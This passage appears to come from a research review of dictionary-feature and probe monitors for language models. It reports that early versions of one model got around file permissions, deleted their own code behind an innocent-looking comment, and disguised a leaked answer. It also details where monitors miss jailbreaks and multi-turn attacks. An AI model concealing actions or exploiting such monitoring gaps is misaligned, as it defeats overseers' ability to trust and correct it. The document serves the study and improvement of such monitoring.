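Detectors trained for one purpose can also fail to fire on unfamiliar data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google already had labelled examples, so they did not have to guess a feature's meaning from its top-activating examples. They asked whether detectors trained on short prompts would work on the other kinds of input Gemini receives.

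The simplest detector was a linear probe that averaged its score over every token. The second used attention, learning to give some tokens more weight than others. The third, which the team selected for further experiments, computed an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest result.

| Share of prompts | Linear, averaged | Attention | Selected design | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
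|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New automated jailbreaks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear detector caught most short attacks and almost no long ones. If 10% of prompts were attacks (far more than in real use), the chance that a prompt was an attack when the detector didn't flag it would be 1.5% for short prompts and still 9.97% for long ones.

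Averaging token scores explains much of this, because a short passage has almost no effect on the average for a very long prompt. Using only the highest-scoring token makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one of their many tokens can trigger one. One detector of that kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected design is a compromise between averaging and using only the highest score.

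On short prompts, the selected design missed 8.6% of attacks and ordinary attention missed 10.0%, which gave little reason to prefer the selected design. The validation data, which the team used to set thresholds and choose between training runs, contained no long prompts. The difference between the designs became clear only because the team also tested on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

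Training an attention detector on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got a similar overall error rate by changing the detector's design while still training on short prompts. They also found that using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts on which the detector was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars are wide.

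The team reports that these findings informed the attack detectors Google now runs in Gemini. Testing for a distribution shift before relying on a monitor is good practice, but this work fixed only one of the shifts. The selected detector missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test set, even though its training data included attacks of that kind. It also missed more than 40% of the new automated jailbreaks. The team says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The long prompts were synthetic, made by combining requests with public code, so results on other long documents could differ.

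### A refusal feature in English and Japanese

A change of language may be another such shift, although the evidence is much weaker. In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter translated harmful requests into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, and measured how each dictionary feature's activation related to whether the model refused. One feature predicted refusal in English (coefficient +0.98) but compliance in Japanese (−0.79). A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of refusal would tend to mistake compliance for refusal in Japanese conversations, and vice versa.

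Chance could explain the reversal. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, and the experimenter picked out those with a statistically significant link to refusal in English. Even if no feature had any real link, about 800 would pass a 5% test, and roughly one of those would show a reversal this strong in Japanese. (This is a rough figure, because it treats the two languages as independent.)

The refusal labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o mini judged only the first 30 tokens of each response. One reader suggested that a Japanese response might begin politely and refuse only after that point. The write-up is inconsistent about which layer the feature came from. Repeating the test on new prompts with full-length responses would show whether there is an effect to explain.

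### Features that exposed a change in behaviour

Dictionary features have also revealed things that ordinary tests missed. The clearest example concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as wrong car maintenance advice, becomes malicious on unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied this in GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They worked out what the ten features meant only after selecting them.

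Four kinds of data went into this:

- part of GPT-4o's own pre-training data, to train the dictionary;
- the 44 questions, to choose the features;
- WebText, a collection of web pages, to describe them;
- LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chats from the Qwen experiment, also to describe them.

The team read the features on both web pages and chats, which showed two uses of the most important feature more clearly than either collection would have alone. In web text, it fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats, it fired on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. The steering results don't depend on either collection.

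The feature's activation had also risen substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. Misalignment appeared in that test when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The early rise shows that the activations of models trained on 5% bad data had started to move in the same direction as those of models that failed the test, but it doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data were secretly misaligned.

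Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that produced it, and the bad training was brief. As a partial check, they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 questions, and the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know what was wrong would then have had to recognise the feature from its description.

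That could be difficult, as a later OpenAI study shows. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad responses to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much it had contributed to the model giving the bad response:

contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector and ā is its average over a large collection of prompts. The vector g measures how the loss on the response changes as the activations change. The estimate is high when the feature is more active than usual and also makes the response more likely. (The choice of prompts for ā is one more place where data enter.)

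The same feature ranked first for a model with emergent misalignment and for another that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Turning it up in well-behaved models increased emergent misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. But GPT-5 described the feature's top-activating examples from WebText as long-form political argument about policy, governance and ideological conflict. It described the text that the model wrote with the feature turned up as provocative and aggressive in style, often with violent rhetoric.

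Someone searching a catalogue for "misalignment" would almost certainly have passed over a feature described as political argumentation. The description is defensible, since angry political writing is often provocative, but WebText showed the feature's usual subject more clearly than its effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the feature because they chose it by its contribution to the behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues may have had much less success because they chose their features by description.

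The persona result seems to hold beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that similar training amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to near normal. The researchers searched a million documents from an open pre-training corpus for the features' sources and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These features apparently respond to fiction about bad behaviour, but they also affect what the model does. A feature for talk about deception might therefore still be useful in some cases.

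In 2025, an Anthropic audit also uncovered a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately given a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who investigated the same model in 2026, point out that earlier methods needed access to the data that had made it misaligned. A probe dataset that contains the hidden behaviour makes a relevant feature much easier to find, but an outside auditor usually won't have one. The 2026 method uses a language model to describe activations in words. It could succeed without that data and usually gets the general theme right, but it sometimes invents details.

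### How Anthropic checked its features in 2026

AI companies publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic tried using dictionary features as a practical tool in the February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and used them much more in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

That second card includes two cases in which early versions of the model covered up something they had done. In one, the model found a way around its file permissions and made the code delete itself afterwards. It added a comment with an innocent explanation, that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote the code, unlike in the lying game, where features with the expected descriptions were not active.

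Anthropic checked its interpretations in these cases against each feature's top-activating examples, the words it promotes, and descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. For some other features, researchers also used steering, which showed that a reasonable description can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. For example, moderately turning up a feature described as "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less for passwords and other credentials it wasn't supposed to use, because it refused more often. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong.

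They also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The results of a steering test on an early version may therefore not hold for the public version. Similarly, a base model's dictionary features can fire in different places after fine-tuning.

In the second case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident. Features for cheating activated once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion activated when the model disguised how much it knew.

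This inference is better supported than most, because related features fired later in the same conversation and so can't have been broken or missing. But they fired when the model was hiding a leaked answer, and planning to look for one might activate different features. A fair test would use searches that the model deliberately made too broad.

Neither case shows how often the features catch misbehaviour, because the researchers started from conversations in which the misbehaviour was visible in the text and then looked at the features. To estimate how often the features miss a cover-up, they would have to check every known cover-up and count those in which the features show no relevant activity.

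Features also helped to find suspicious conversations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. This is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but a percentile only ranks transcripts. If the threshold comes from the transcripts themselves, the system will flag about 1% of them for each feature, regardless of how many contain misbehaviour.

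One feature, described as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired on terms like "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. It is hard to tell from this whether the feature tracks something like guilt or just the vocabulary. If it tracks only the vocabulary, it would miss a model that did the same thing without commenting on it.

The card is more cautious about evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers fitted a direction to prompts with and without a statement such as "this is a test". The direction was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. As a control, the team applied that method to about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the model and found signs of unspoken suspicion in only seven. This is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate, but it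 doesn't measure how many cases the method misses, because nobody has an independent record of when the model suspects a test.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who can't test a monitor on every kind of input can still try to notice when an input is unlike those they tested. For the Gemini detectors, a simple length check would have done this. The short training attacks were all under 10,000 tokens, so researchers could have treated the lack of a flag on a much longer prompt as no evidence either way. Combining a detector with Gemini 2.5 Flash wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem, because Flash receives only the prompts on which the detector is uncertain, and a detector can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar data.

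Most shifts are harder to see than length. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use an SAE to measure how unusual an input looks inside the model:

score = (reconstruction error ÷ s) + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ).

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it fired. The first part of the score is high when the dictionary can't rebuild the activations, and the second is high when rare features fire. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 4.4 to the score if it fired on 10% of the training examples, and 13.8 if it fired on 0.1%.

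The team tested the idea by adding typos to text. In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, an error in every word activated nearly 30% more features. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0% and also increased the number of active features. Suresh and colleagues also report that successful jailbreaks look unfamiliar by this kind of measure.

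*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's features with the average for the class the network assigns to it. An image counts as unfamiliar if it resembles that class in few respects. On one network, this method had an average AUC of 0.92 across eight unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.89 for the best of seven other methods.

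The method's results varied widely around this average. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it failed to flag 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, but 84% of images from a dataset designed to be hard to distinguish from the familiar one. Familiarity checks are therefore weakest on the inputs where a description is most likely to seem applicable.

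This study also tested descriptions directly. GPT-5.5 described each feature from the 25 training images that activated it most. When a familiar image activated a feature, the description tended to fit the image. It fitted less well when the image was unfamiliar, whether it showed a new kind of object or a known object in an altered form. The gap varied between layers.

Both methods measure how far a passage is from the SAE's training data, but a feature's description may rest on a much smaller set of examples. They therefore don't quite show a monitor's user whether the description holds for a new passage. The Pile contains plenty of code, so a passage about computer viruses would count as close to the training data of an SAE trained on it, even if everyone who checked the "names of bacteria" feature used medical text. Suresh and colleagues' score could be adapted by calculating s and pᵢ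 on the passages used to check the description. The features for software in the virus passage would then count as rare and raise the score.

Even an adapted check would probably miss some of the most important cases. "I am a Liberal" is an ordinary sentence, and a model that lies in a routine work report may produce text that looks entirely familiar. To test a monitor on such lies, researchers need examples they know are lies.
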